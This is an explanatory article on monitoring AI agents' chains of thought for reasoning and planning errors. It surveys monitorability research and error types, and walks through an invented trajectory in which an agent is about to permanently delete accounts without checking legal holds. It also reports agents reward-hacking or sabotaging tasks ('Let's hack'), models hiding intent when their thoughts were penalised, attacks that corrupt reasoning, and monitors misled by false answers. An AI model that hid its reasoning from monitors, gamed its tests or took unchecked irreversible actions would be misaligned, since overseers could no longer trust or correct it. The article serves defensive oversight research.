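# Monitoring the reasoning of AI agents for errors in thinking and planning

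## What a monitor of an agent's reasoning does

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that works through a task over many turns by calling tools and acting on the results. A coding agent, for example, may read a bug report, search the source files, edit one of them, run the tests and then edit again. Between these actions, the model writes text for itself to work out what to do next. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. Most of it is in ordinary language, so a monitor, which is usually another language model, can read it while the agent works and look for a false step, a misread instruction or a plan that cannot succeed.

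An agent's trajectory is the full record of its run: the instructions, chain of thought, tool calls, tool results and output. A monitor may see all of this or only part. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, compared monitors that saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answer, or everything. Monitors with the whole trajectory generally did best, and the chain of thought alone was far more useful than the actions and final answer alone. Much of that testing concerned misbehaviour, but seeing everything also helps a monitor catch errors. If an agent writes that the tests passed when the tool result records a failure, a monitor needs both pieces of text to see the mistake.

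Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell what an agent is doing, and why, from the available evidence. It depends on the monitor as well as on the text. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reasons in French under a monitor that does not understand French. The monitor cannot use the reasoning, even though it may contain all the necessary information.

### Why models write out their reasoning

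Researchers developed the chain of thought to help language models solve problems, not to make them easier to oversee. They found that models solved more problems when prompted to work step by step. Developers then used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write at length before they answer or act. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to a high reward. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the effect as a search for the chains of thought that are most useful for reaching a highly rewarded final answer.

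The text is therefore worth reading, because some of it helped to produce the result. It is also rough, because when the reward depends only on the final answer, no one grades the chain of thought for clarity or for the soundness of each step. A correct answer can follow several mistaken steps. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, OpenAI researcher Korbak (2025) calls it luck that capable models came to reason in natural language, when they might have reasoned in vectors of numbers that no one can read.

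### One monitoring call

*Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for reasoning errors that runs alongside the model it observes. The monitor is an ordinary language model with a special prompt and no extra training. The system calls it as soon as the observed model completes a step, defined as a stretch of text up to a blank line.

The monitor's input is the original problem, any background material, and an ordered list of all the steps so far, ending with the current one. It needs the problem and the earlier steps because some errors, such as contradicting an earlier statement or drifting away from the goal, can't be detected from a single step.

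The monitor must then decide whether the current step contains an error, using the prompt's definitions of nine error types. These cover misreading the problem, reasoning or calculating incorrectly, and managing the work badly, such as getting stuck in a loop. Two rules limit false alarms. The monitor must judge only the current step, since it has already checked the earlier ones, and it may flag only statements that the model presents as settled, not guesses or questions the model asks itself.

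The monitor returns a verdict with five fields: whether there is an error, its type, a confidence between 0 and 1, a word-for-word quotation of the faulty passage, and a short explanation. If the verdict reports an error, the system sends an interrupt and the model stops generating; otherwise, the model continues.

In an invented example, an agent has to book six train tickets for no more than £900. Before buying them, it writes that six tickets at £160 come to £860, which is within budget. The monitor should return a positive flag, the code for a calculation error, a high confidence, the sentence containing the sum, and a note that the correct total is £960. If the agent instead writes that an earlier train might be cheaper, the monitor should not flag the sentence, even if the earlier train turns out not to be cheaper.

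Wang and colleagues tested their monitor on mathematics and question-answering problems, where the model writes but does not act. With an agent, the monitor must also read tool results, and it has a natural deadline just before the next tool call. The response to a flag also matters more, because halting an agent leaves its task half done. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) lists other responses: the system can block the flagged output, replace it with a safer action or pass it on for closer review. The paper adds that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful where having the model try again takes few resources. If the monitor flags an error, the system can also give the monitor's explanation to the agent and let it correct the step. A separate problem is that calling a second model at every step is expensive at scale.

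### The argument for reading the chain of thought

The standard argument for this kind of monitoring comes from the same paper by Korbak and colleagues, who work at several AI companies, research groups and the UK AI Security Institute. They wrote the paper with misbehaviour in mind. The argument has two parts, one about what models must do and one about what they tend to do.

The first part starts from the transformer, the architecture of nearly all leading models. A transformer produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, information passes upwards through a fixed stack of layers. A result in an upper layer can reach a lower layer, where further work on it could begin, only through the token that the model writes. A calculation that needs more consecutive steps than the stack can perform must therefore pass through the text at some point. The chain of thought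 acts as working memory, much as paper does for someone doing long division.

Korbak and colleagues derive from this the "externalized reasoning property": on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and humans can understand that chain of thought by default. The first part of this claim has stronger support because it follows from the architecture. The second part is an observation about current models, which learned from human writing and mostly still use words as humans do, but a model could in principle give its tokens private meanings.

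The argument also rests on models' tendency to write out reasoning even when the task does not require it. Before exploiting a flaw in their tests or sabotaging a task, agents have written phrases such as "Let's hack" with no evident need to. In his talk, Korbak adds that models struggle to keep information out of the chain of thought even when a prompt tells them to. This tendency gives weaker assurance than a need to write out reasoning would, because a change in training could remove it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the success of monitoring so far is due to that need and how much to the tendency.

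They also acknowledge that the property guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text. Other relevant reasoning may stay in the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The text may then be a poor guide to what produced the action, which is the problem of faithfulness. Some harmful actions also need little reasoning. For both reasons, a chain of thought that shows no sign of a problem is weak evidence that the agent is acting safely.

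"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" argues that ordinary engineering decisions could make it harder or impossible to monitor a model's reasoning by reading its chain of thought. Heavier reinforcement learning might make the text drift away from legible English. Developers might grade the chain of thought directly, for brevity, style or valid steps, and so teach models to write what scores well. Training pressure on the final answer can indirectly have a similar effect, because the same network writes both. New architectures might carry out long reasoning internally, without writing any text.

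The evidence on these dangers is uneven, but it is clear enough to act on for direct grading. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and led the models to hide their intent. Error monitoring may face the same problem, because a tool that spots bad steps is an obvious candidate for a training signal, and using it that way may make the reasoning it monitors less reliable. As for the scale of reinforcement learning, OpenAI found no material loss of monitorability over two of its large training runs, but warns that these are only two data points.

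There are early results on one new architecture, the looped model, which passes information through the same layers several times before each token and so does more computation that doesn't appear in its chain of thought. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two small looped models with increasing numbers of loops. When the monitor saw only the chain of thought and the test put the model under pressure to conceal its reasoning, monitorability fell with more loops on tasks in logic, science and engineering, but stayed fairly stable on the other five kinds of task. These results give some support to the worry about new architectures, though both models were far smaller than those in commercial use.

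### Error and misbehaviour

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says monitoring can catch "harmful intent or flawed reasoning" before an agent acts. The past successes it lists are all cases of intent, such as reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) and scheming. This imbalance is typical of the field, which makes it important to distinguish the two kinds of failure.

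*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, separates misalignment from mistakes by what the system knows. A misaligned system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, while a system that makes a mistake does not know its outputs will lead to that harm. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. The paper uses "knowing" very broadly, to include learned biases that resemble instincts, and accepts that real cases can mix the categories. It then sets mistakes aside because, it argues, normal safety engineering makes severe harm from them much less likely. It counts harm as severe only if it affects humanity as a whole, which excludes a burnt-out line or a deleted database even though these are serious losses for the people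 affected.

There is evidence that many failures have no hidden aim behind them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models from 2025 on the same questions at least 30 times each and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error consists of bias, which is giving the same wrong answer repeatedly, and variance, which is giving different answers on different runs. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance, measured from 0 to 1. It rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, in both science questions and coding tasks. It was also higher in longer attempts than in shorter attempts at the same question, even though their accuracy was about the same. Failures caused by variance have no motive for a monitor to find. Running the step again often fixes them, but a consistent error will recur however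 many times the step is repeated, and only checking the content will expose it.

The working-memory argument for monitoring misbehaviour applies almost unchanged to errors, because it does not depend on intent. If a task is hard enough that the agent has to write out intermediate results, it writes out the wrong ones too, and the monitor can see later steps build on them. Deliberate concealment is also less of a concern, since an agent that does not know it has made an error has no reason to hide it. Errors in easy steps are harder to catch, because a model can do a short sum without writing it out, and the monitor then sees a wrong figure with no working to check.

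A monitor can see the significance of "Let's hack" without knowing much about the program. To detect an error, it has to know the right answer or work it out, because the agent states errors with the same assurance as truths. OpenAI found that more capable models generally make better monitors, and capability probably matters even more for detecting errors. In the same study, asking the agent follow-up questions, such as whether it had done something "sketchy", improved detection. Such a question can lead the agent to disclose something it had left unwritten, but it can reveal an error the agent hasn't noticed only if it causes the agent to check its work again.

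Published monitorability scores are also less informative about error than they seem. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) graded five reasoning models on legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Every model scored above 95 per cent on both. But the paper scored only chains that ended in a correct answer, and by its definition a confused or mistaken chain can still be perfectly legible. Guan and colleagues also left out wrong answers when they tested whether a monitor could tell which theorem a model had used, because a model may apply the right theorem and then make a multiplication mistake. Both choices suit the studies' purposes, but they exclude the chains that an error monitor is meant to catch.

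Newer monitors cover both honest mistakes and deliberate misbehavior. *OwlSight* (2026) uses a test suite of 11 categories, including instruction following, hallucination, deception and sabotage. A buyer would learn little about how well the monitor finds honest mistakes from a single average across all the categories.

### Two meanings of "pragmatic"

Agents seldom state their errors explicitly, so a monitor should also attend to the wording around them. In linguistics, pragmatics is the study of what people convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. When a colleague reports that some of the tests passed, the listener infers that others failed, although the colleague did not say so. A chain of thought may carry information in the same way. For example, "This should work now", straight after an edit, suggests that the agent has not run the code. Hedges, sudden reversals and the omission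 of expected checks are also pragmatic signals. These cues may not mean the same thing in a model's text as they would from a person, because training shaped that text to reach answers and not to inform a listener, so their meaning needs to be tested.

Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside models, use "pragmatic" to mean practical. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a Google DeepMind team's shift away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes the same change as a move to proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a real safety problem. The team advises starting with the simplest methods, including prompting, reading the chain of thought, and probes (small classifiers trained on a model's activations), and designing something more complex only after those have failed. The title of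 the paper by Emmons and colleagues also uses "pragmatic" in this sense. A monitor that looks for hedges would be reading a signal that is pragmatic in the linguistic sense, but an interpretability researcher who takes this practical approach would keep the monitor only if it found errors that a plain prompt had missed.

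## Deciding which errors to look for

A monitor can miss whole kinds of error if its prompt asks only whether there are any errors. When Wang and colleagues removed the list of error types from their monitor's prompt, one version of the monitor located only 2 per cent of reasoning loops, compared with 94 per cent with the list. It located 92 per cent of calculation errors with or without the list, probably because language models check calculations without being told to. Developers therefore need to decide on the list early, and it matters most for errors in how a model manages its work.

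### Errors in reasoning

Wang and colleagues group their nine error types by stage. The examples in this table are invented and all use the same problem, in which pens cost £3 each, every third pen is free, and a customer takes seven. Two pens are free, so the right answer is £15.

| Stage | Error | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Misinterpretation | Mistakes what the problem asks | It works out how many pens £7 will buy. |
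| Reading | Missing constraint | Leaves out a stated condition | It charges for all seven pens and gets £21. |
| Reading | Symbol mapping error | Turns the words into the wrong formula | It treats "every third pen free" as a third off the total and gets £14. |
| Working | Logical fallacy | Draws a conclusion that does not follow | "The first seven pens include two free ones, so every later seven will too." (Pens 15 to 21 include three.) |
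| Working | Calculation error | Gets a sum or procedure wrong | "Five pens at £3 come to £18." |
| Working | Inconsistency | Contradicts an earlier step | It finds that two pens are free, then charges for six. |
| Managing | Reasoning loop | Repeats itself without getting further | It counts the free pens again and again and never reaches a price. |
| Managing | Goal deviation | Wanders off or forgets the goal | It starts to compare the prices of pens in other shops. |
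| Managing | Premature conclusion | Answers without the steps to support it | It writes "£18" with no working. |

It can be hard to tell which type of error a model has made. A model that answers £21 may have overlooked the free pens or misunderstood the offer. The label still helps in choosing a response, because an agent can redo a sum on the spot, but after a misreading it has to go back to the instruction and reconsider everything that followed.

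Wang and colleagues had people label 4,155 chains of thought to check that all nine types occur in practice. About three-quarters of the chains came from deliberate attacks, in which someone plants text or tokens to corrupt the model's reasoning. In ordinary attempts at one set of hard mathematics problems, logical fallacies made up 35 per cent of the errors and calculation errors 25 per cent, while errors in managing the work were nearly absent. Wang and colleagues conclude that these management errors strongly suggest tampering. That may be true of mathematics, but it is a poor rule for agents, which can loop and drift without any attacker.

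### Errors in planning

An agent's actions change things outside the text, so its monitor must also look for other types of error. Automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, defines exactly when a plan is valid. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which change the state of the world. From a starting state s₀, action a₁ leads to state s₁, a₂ leads to s₂, and so on. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold in the state just before it and the final state satisfies the goal.

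An action with an unmet precondition may belong in the plan but come too early or after something has changed. *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) gives the example of a travel-planning agent that tries to write its final plan before it has any hotel information. Its error scheme also has a label for the opposite fault, in which the agent has everything it needs but does not finish.

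Agents often violate preconditions because they act without checking the state of the world. A monitor should treat the missing check as an error even when the agent guesses correctly, because an agent that keeps skipping the check will fail when it guesses wrong.

An agent may also fail to notice that no valid plan exists for its goal. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 400 impossible tasks and counted how often they declined. All 12 noticed contradictory requirements more often than missing information. GPT-5 declined 80 per cent of the contradictory tasks but only 40 per cent of those that lacked information, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 72 and 19 per cent respectively. A model can read a contradiction in the text, but to notice missing information it must work out what the task requires.

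Definitions of loops and drift should not count sensible behaviour as an error. Repeating a call can be sensible, so *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs* counts a repeated action as an error only if nothing has changed since the agent last took it. An agent can also reach a goal by several routes, and leaving one of them is not drift. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) therefore counts a tool call as progress if it produces new information that at least one valid route needs. A failed run shows "irrecoverable drift" if the agent makes progress, then makes a call that adds nothing, and never makes progress again. If the agent does make progress again, the run shows "weak recovery". Benchmark designers know the valid routes and so can apply these definitions exactly, but a monitor of a live agent has to estimate the routes.

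Drift and loops can also occur together. *Multi²* (2026) describes agents that lost track of their objective while looking for a plant in a simulated environment, then kept issuing commands that the environment had already rejected.

### Checking plans against formal rules

Sun and colleagues judged most of the plans in their benchmark with a language model, which can itself make mistakes. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, used a stricter check. They wrote 50 tasks in ordinary language, ten in each of five domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms, delivering packages, distributing traffic between servers and assigning patients to hospital beds. Ten of the tasks were impossible. Each task had a formal model, hidden from the agents, written in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. A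 validator program used this model to check whether each action was possible and whether the final state met the goal.

In one task, the agent must move all traffic onto the first of two servers and switch off the second. The shortest valid plan has four actions: release a portion of traffic from the second server, assign it to the first, assign a waiting portion to the first, and switch off the second. An agent that begins by switching off the second server violates a precondition, because that server is still carrying traffic.

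The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 2.0 models in two settings. Offline, the model received a full description and wrote a complete plan or declared the task impossible. This setting used six prompting strategies, ranging from a direct request to a search over many partial plans. Online, an agent used several tools to inspect the state and one to change it, and a single impossible action ended the run. The three online designs were ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool calls; Reflexion, which adds written lessons from earlier errors; and a version of ReAct with a critic that reviews each proposed action. Each model ran once on every task with each method, for a total of 1,800 runs.

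The best offline combination, GPT-4o with a chain of thought, solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks. The best online agent, GPT-4o with ReAct, solved 16. Every model did worse online. An online agent could always have copied the offline method by fetching the description with four tool calls, writing the whole plan, and then carrying it out, so the environment can't account for the gap.

Unmet preconditions accounted for 84 per cent of online failures on solvable tasks. The agents checked the current state before only 7 per cent of their actions, even though their instructions advised them to check when unsure. This explains why the inspection tools didn't help them, but not why they did worse than offline models, which had no such tools. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think a more likely explanation is that the agents committed to one action at a time before they had a complete plan, based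 on beliefs they rarely checked. The researchers did not test this explanation separately.

Neither form of self-monitoring, Reflexion or the critic, did better than plain ReAct with any model. With the critic, 66 per cent of runs on solvable tasks ended in an unmet precondition, against 67 per cent without it. The share of runs that used up their allowance of calls rose from 0.6 to 15 per cent, because each rejected proposal counted towards the limit. The critic was the same model as the agent, read the same history and could not inspect the state, so it could not look up facts that the agent had never looked up. A monitor with read-only access to the agent's environment could. Where a formal model of the task exists, the researchers recommend a validator that blocks impossible actions.

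The systems recognised an impossible task in only 32 of 360 runs, and 13 of those were on a single task. They wrongly declared a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 runs. A monitor for such agents should check whether the goal is achievable, because the agent is unlikely to do so.

The paper acknowledges several limits. The benchmark is small, and none of the differences between strategies or between agent designs was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The tasks involved no chance, hidden information or other agents. Ending a run at the first impossible action also puts online agents at a disadvantage, because they might have recovered after an error message. The researchers adapted the published methods, and other versions might perform differently. They chose models without training for long reasoning, and these models are now old. In the benchmark by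 Sun and colleagues, GPT-4o produced a correct full plan for 20 per cent of tasks and GPT-5 for 75 per cent, so this study's failure rates are probably higher than those of current agents. The types of error are a safer guide to current agents than the rates, since GPT-5 still accepted most of the tasks that lacked necessary information.

### An invented trajectory

No real agent produced the trajectory below. It brings several of these errors together in one task, and the line numbers are for reference.

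| Line | Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instruction | Today is 1 October 2026. Delete all customer accounts that have been inactive for two years. Some may be under legal hold. |
| 2 | Chain of thought | Two years before 1 October 2026 is 1 October 2025, so I need the accounts with no login since then. |
| 3 | Chain of thought | "Some" means that only a handful are on hold, so there is no need to ask the legal team for a list. |
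| 4 | Chain of thought | The accounts table has a legal_hold column, so a filter on it will leave those accounts out. |
| 5 | Tool call | Count the accounts with no login since 1 October 2025. |
| 6 | Tool result | 4,212 accounts. |
| 7 | Chain of thought | I'll export a backup of these accounts before I delete them. |
| 8 | Tool call | Export the 4,212 accounts to backup storage. |
| 9 | Tool result | Error: backup storage is full. Largest folder: sales reports. |
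| 10 | Tool call | Export the 4,212 accounts to backup storage. |
| 11 | Tool result | Error: backup storage is full. Largest folder: sales reports. |
| 12 | Tool call | Export the 4,212 accounts to backup storage. |
| 13 | Tool result | Error: backup storage is full. Largest folder: sales reports. |
| 14 | Chain of thought | The sales reports are in a mess. I'll sort them into folders by year so that people can find them. |
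| 15 | Tool call | Sort the sales reports into folders by year. |
| 16 | Tool result | Sorted 1,930 files. |
| 17 | Chain of thought | The reports are in order now. The backup was only a precaution, and the filter will deal with the holds. This should be fine. |
| 18 | Tool call, not yet run | Permanently delete every account with no login since 1 October 2025 and no entry in the legal_hold column. |

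In the imagined company, the legal_hold column exists, but the legal team stopped updating it in 2024 and now keeps its list in another system. Nothing in the trajectory records this.

### How much the monitor needs to see

A monitor can catch the date error from line 2 alone, because the sentence contains both dates and they are only one year apart. To catch the misreading in line 3, it also needs the instruction, in which "some" sets no upper limit and "may" suggests that the writer does not know how many accounts are on hold. "This should be fine" in line 17 can be spotted without other context, but a monitor that looks only for false statements would miss it, because it is a pragmatic signal. The agent wrote it instead of running a check, just before a permanent deletion.

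Other errors become visible only when the monitor compares several steps. The first repeat of the export, at line 10, is defensible because storage errors sometimes clear by themselves. The next repeat, at line 12, follows two identical errors and is no more likely to succeed. Sorting the reports into folders counts as drift because it frees no space and has nothing to do with deleting accounts, although it looks harmless by itself. Moving the reports elsewhere might have helped with the backup. The monitor can notice that line 17 abandons the planned backup only if it has also read line 7.

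The assumption in line 4 is harder to catch because the error is something the agent didn't do. At line 4, the agent can still look at the column. By line 18 it hasn't, and the monitor can confirm this only by searching the whole trajectory for a query.

Even then, the monitor can detect only that the agent has not checked the column. Finding out that the column is out of date requires consulting the legal team's list, which is outside the trajectory. A monitor without access to that list is in the same position as the critic in the planning study, but it can still prevent the harm by requiring the agent to ask the legal team before deleting anything. The agent lacks information it needs to carry out the instruction safely, and the models tested by Sun and colleagues often missed this kind of gap.

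### Severity and reversibility

A monitor that treats every error alike will interrupt the agent over trivial ones. One way to set priorities is to focus on errors from which the agent does not recover. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) labelled 170 failed agent runs and marked the critical failure in each, which they define as the earliest failure in the chain of causes from which the agent does not recover. In 44 runs of one system, they found 295 failures, of which only 44 were critical, one per run. The rest included slips that the agents overcame and consequences of earlier failures.

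Misreading a tool's output was the critical failure in a fifth to a third of the runs from each of the four sources. One agent, for example, reported 11 available T-shirt options when the tool had returned a different number. Failure to follow instructions or an agreed plan accounted for a similar share. A malformed tool call was critical in only one of the 170 runs, probably because the tool rejects the call and the agent can try again. Misread tool results therefore belong on the list of errors to look for, and malformed calls can have a low priority.

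"Critical" here refers to the task and not to damage in the world. A fruitless web search and a wrongly deleted database can each contain one critical failure. To take account of damage, a developer also has to ask how much an action could cost and whether anyone could undo it. A simple rule is to stop the agent when

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the suspected error is real, L is the loss if the action goes ahead with the error, and c is the cost of stopping to check. Suppose that a check costs £20 of staff time and that wrongly deleting accounts under legal hold would cost £50,000. The monitor should then stop the agent even if the probability of an error is only 0.05 per cent. If a backup existed and restoring the accounts cost £200, the threshold would rise to 10 per cent. For the sorted reports, which someone could put back for perhaps £25, it would be 80 per cent.

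The priority of an error therefore depends on the action that relies on it. The wrong date in line 2 does no damage at line 5, where the agent only counts accounts. At line 18, the agent would use the same date to permanently delete customers who last logged in 18 months ago. A monitor could record the errors in lines 2 to 4 as they occur and let the agent continue with its harmless queries, but it should block the deletion until the agent has corrected the date and obtained the legal team's list. The loop at lines 8 to 13 mostly wastes time, and a fixed limit on identical calls would end it without a language model.

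## Checking the reasoning step by step

After deciding which errors matter, a developer needs a procedure for finding them. If the monitor is a language model, the developer has to decide where a step ends, how much of the earlier text the monitor sees, what to ask it, what form its verdict takes and what happens when it flags a step. Wang and colleagues published their monitor's full prompt and compared the monitor with other methods, so their choices are a useful starting point.

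### Setting up the monitor

Wang and colleagues treat each blank line as the end of a step. A program can find these breaks instantly, and the monitor can check one step while the model writes the next. The rule fails when a model leaves no blank lines. In one test, a small model repeated filler phrases in a loop without any breaks, so the monitor received the whole loop as one step. The monitor detected the loop but quoted so much of it that it ran out of space before explaining the error. The run took 50 seconds with the monitor and 42 without it. Wang and colleagues suggest limiting the length of a step, which would have prevented this failure.

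Checking reasoning in smaller steps locates errors more precisely but requires more checks. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) treats every sentence as a step. Its 13 test chains contained 2,030 sentences, 859 of which made no checkable claim. For an agent, a step should end no later than the next tool call, because the monitor has to finish before the agent acts.

Chen and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, OpenAI and Google gave outside developers only summaries of their models' reasoning, while DeepSeek and Mistral provided the raw text. A summary may leave out the step that contains an error.

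Wang and colleagues' monitor sees all the earlier steps. In a long run, this history takes a lot of computation to re-read and may not fit into the monitor's input. To diagnose failed runs, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, instead have the model read one segment in full, along with summaries of all the others. Their system found the decisive error in 53 per cent of runs, compared with 45 per cent without the segments. A live monitor could use the same method, but it would have summaries of earlier segments only.

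The prompt should define an error as well as list the types. Wang and colleagues tested a comparison method that simply asked GPT-4o whether the reasoning contained factual errors, and it flagged 84 per cent of sound chains. Their own prompt, run on Gemini 3 Flash, flagged 1 per cent. The two methods used different models, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. Removing the list of error types from their prompt left its rate at 1 per cent, which suggests that a longer list need not cause more false alarms.

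A fixed format lets a program read the verdict and act on it. The program can also search the step for the word-for-word quotation and reject the flag if the model never wrote those words. The confidence score needs testing before use. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight monitors could estimate the probability that a solution contained an error. Given one flawed and one sound solution, Anthropic's Fable 5 would give the flawed one the higher score about 90 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek V4 Flash did slightly worse than chance. Even a monitor that ranks solutions well may be wrong nearly half the time when it reports 90 per cent confidence. Before using the score as the probability in a stopping rule, a developer should compare it with results on labelled cases.

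Wang and colleagues halt the model after every flag. This works well when the model is stuck in a loop, because anything it writes afterwards is wasted. With an agent, the stopping rule can determine when to halt. For smaller errors, a warning lets the agent correct itself, although a false warning may lead it to abandon a correct step. For errors that can do no damage yet, it is enough to log the flag, which doesn't interrupt the run.

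### Results on mathematics and question answering

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on 450 flawed chains of thought. Their results fit a sample of 50 chains for each of the nine error types, although they describe it as 50 chains from each of six datasets, which would total only 300. They mainly measured how often a method identified the step with the first error.

The fact-checking prompt did this in 36 per cent of chains. A process reward model, trained to score individual steps of a solution, did so in 68 per cent. The monitor's rate ranged from 69 per cent with GPT-4o to 87 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. It reached 84 per cent with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, so a good monitor doesn't have to be large. In a separate test on 193 sound chains, the Gemini version raised two false alarms and the process reward model raised seven.

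Missing constraints were the hardest errors to find. The Gemini version of the monitor located only 42 per cent of them, and no version located more than 50 per cent. A monitor can detect a faulty sum from the step alone, but to notice a missing constraint it must compare the step with everything the problem asked for. This is a serious weakness in a monitor for AI agents, because their instructions often contain many constraints.

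The researchers also ran the monitor live against deliberate attacks. One attack made DeepSeek-V3.2 give a wrong answer in 78 per cent of attempts without the monitor and in none with it. However, the researchers counted a halted attempt as a success for the monitor, even though the model hadn't answered the question. The benefit is clearer for an attack that traps a model in a loop, where the monitor cut the running time from 428 seconds to less than 4.

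These results probably overstate how well the monitor would find an agent's ordinary mistakes. Many of the errors came from attacks, which tend to leave obvious traces, and many of the problems were school mathematics that the monitor could have solved itself.

### Judging an argument by its conclusion

Researchers who test monitors often give them the correct answer, which a monitor of a live agent would not have. A monitor with the answer can judge a solution without reading the reasoning. If the final answer is wrong, there must be an error somewhere, and if it is right, the reasoning is easy to trust. Yeadon and colleagues investigated whether the answer helps monitors check the reasoning or only the conclusion.

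The researchers wanted to study how to monitor harmful behaviour, but models rarely misbehave on demand, and planted faults may not resemble natural ones. They instead used reasoning errors on hard technical problems, which occur naturally and which experts can locate. The most useful cases are solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, because they resemble reward hacking, where the output looks acceptable but the process behind it is not. The experiment is therefore indirect evidence about monitoring harmful behaviour and direct evidence about monitoring errors.

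The problems were 79 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a very difficult test. The researchers had excluded questions that needed images, were easy to guess or tested only recall. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question in numbered steps, producing 237 solutions.

Each solution received two labels, one for whether the final answer was correct and one for the first false step. A false claim counted as an error even if the model later corrected it. Trying an approach and dropping it did not count, and neither did a plausible claim without a proof. For example, if the model misreads a height of R as 2R in step 2, then makes a separate mistake in step 7 that determines the answer, the first error is in step 2. The annotators therefore did not have to decide which error caused the wrong answer.

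Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 debated the labels for all 237. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. The physicists and the models agreed on whether a solution contained an error in 79 per cent of cases. When both named a faulty step, they chose the same one 51 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent expected by chance. Some of the monitors' apparent misses may therefore be defensible judgements about the solutions.

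The final labels gave 130 sound solutions, 83 with a wrong answer and 24 with a right answer but an error in the reasoning. Eight monitors then checked the solutions under several conditions. The main measure was balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (true-positive rate + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2

The true-positive rate is the share of flawed solutions the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of sound ones it flags. Guessing scores 0.5. The table shows averages across the monitors.

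| What the monitor saw | Balanced accuracy | Flawed solutions in which it named the first false step |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, no reference answer | 0.61 | 20% |
| Whole solution, no reference answer | 0.64 | 26% |
| Whole solution, with the answer described as unverified | 0.71 | 29% |
| Whole solution, with the answer described as correct | 0.80 | 38% |
| Whole solution, with the answer revealed after a first verdict | 0.78 | 42% |

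Knowing the correct answer helped the monitors find errors almost only in solutions with a wrong final answer, where the share they flagged rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 flawed solutions with a right answer, the share flagged fell by 8 points, which could be chance. The prompt had warned the monitors that a correct answer can follow a false step. A program that only compared the final answers with the reference would score 0.89, higher than the monitors' average in any condition.

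Yeadon and colleagues then kept the reasoning the same and changed only the answer they described as correct. When they told seven monitors that a solution's wrong answer was correct, the share of flawed solutions flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had previously named the exact faulty step without help. The monitor still passed the solution in 98 of these cases after seeing the false answer, but in only 2 after seeing the true one.

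A wrong reference answer also led monitors to flag sound solutions, raising the flag rate by 58 points. Of the new flags, 83 per cent were on a step inside the reasoning, where the annotators had found nothing wrong. More capable monitors were also misled. Fable 5 flagged 83 per cent of the flawed solutions when given no reference answer, but 19 per cent when given a false one.

This swap is the strongest evidence in the paper, because each comparison uses identical reasoning. The 24 flawed solutions with right answers are weaker evidence. In 22 of them, the error did not affect the argument for the final answer. In one of the other two, the model concluded correctly that a violin mute lowers a resonance frequency, but its argument was about amplitude.

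False reference answers also occur without anyone planting them. The researchers closely reviewed 99 questions and judged the reference answer incorrect or physically defective in 16 of them. A passing test plays a similar role for a coding agent, and a monitor that sees it first may accept faulty reasoning. It seems safer to ask for a verdict on the reasoning before showing the test result. In the experiment, that order gave the best results for locating errors, although monitors still withdrew some correct flags once they saw the answer.

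Checking one step at a time did slightly worse than reading the whole solution. Part of the reason is that false alarms accumulate. If a monitor wrongly flags each sound step with probability f, and these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n sound steps is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a monitor has an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly flagging each sound step, its chance of raising at least one false alarm is 11 per cent over 12 steps and 63 per cent over 100. When checking step by step, Fable 5 raised a false alarm on about 3 per cent of sound solutions and DeepSeek V4 Flash on about 82 per cent. A developer should therefore measure false alarms over whole runs of realistic length before letting a monitor halt anything.

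### Finding the decisive error in a long run

An agent's run may contain dozens of errors, and whoever has to repair the agent needs to know which of them caused the failure. Researchers call this task failure attribution. Deng and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed:

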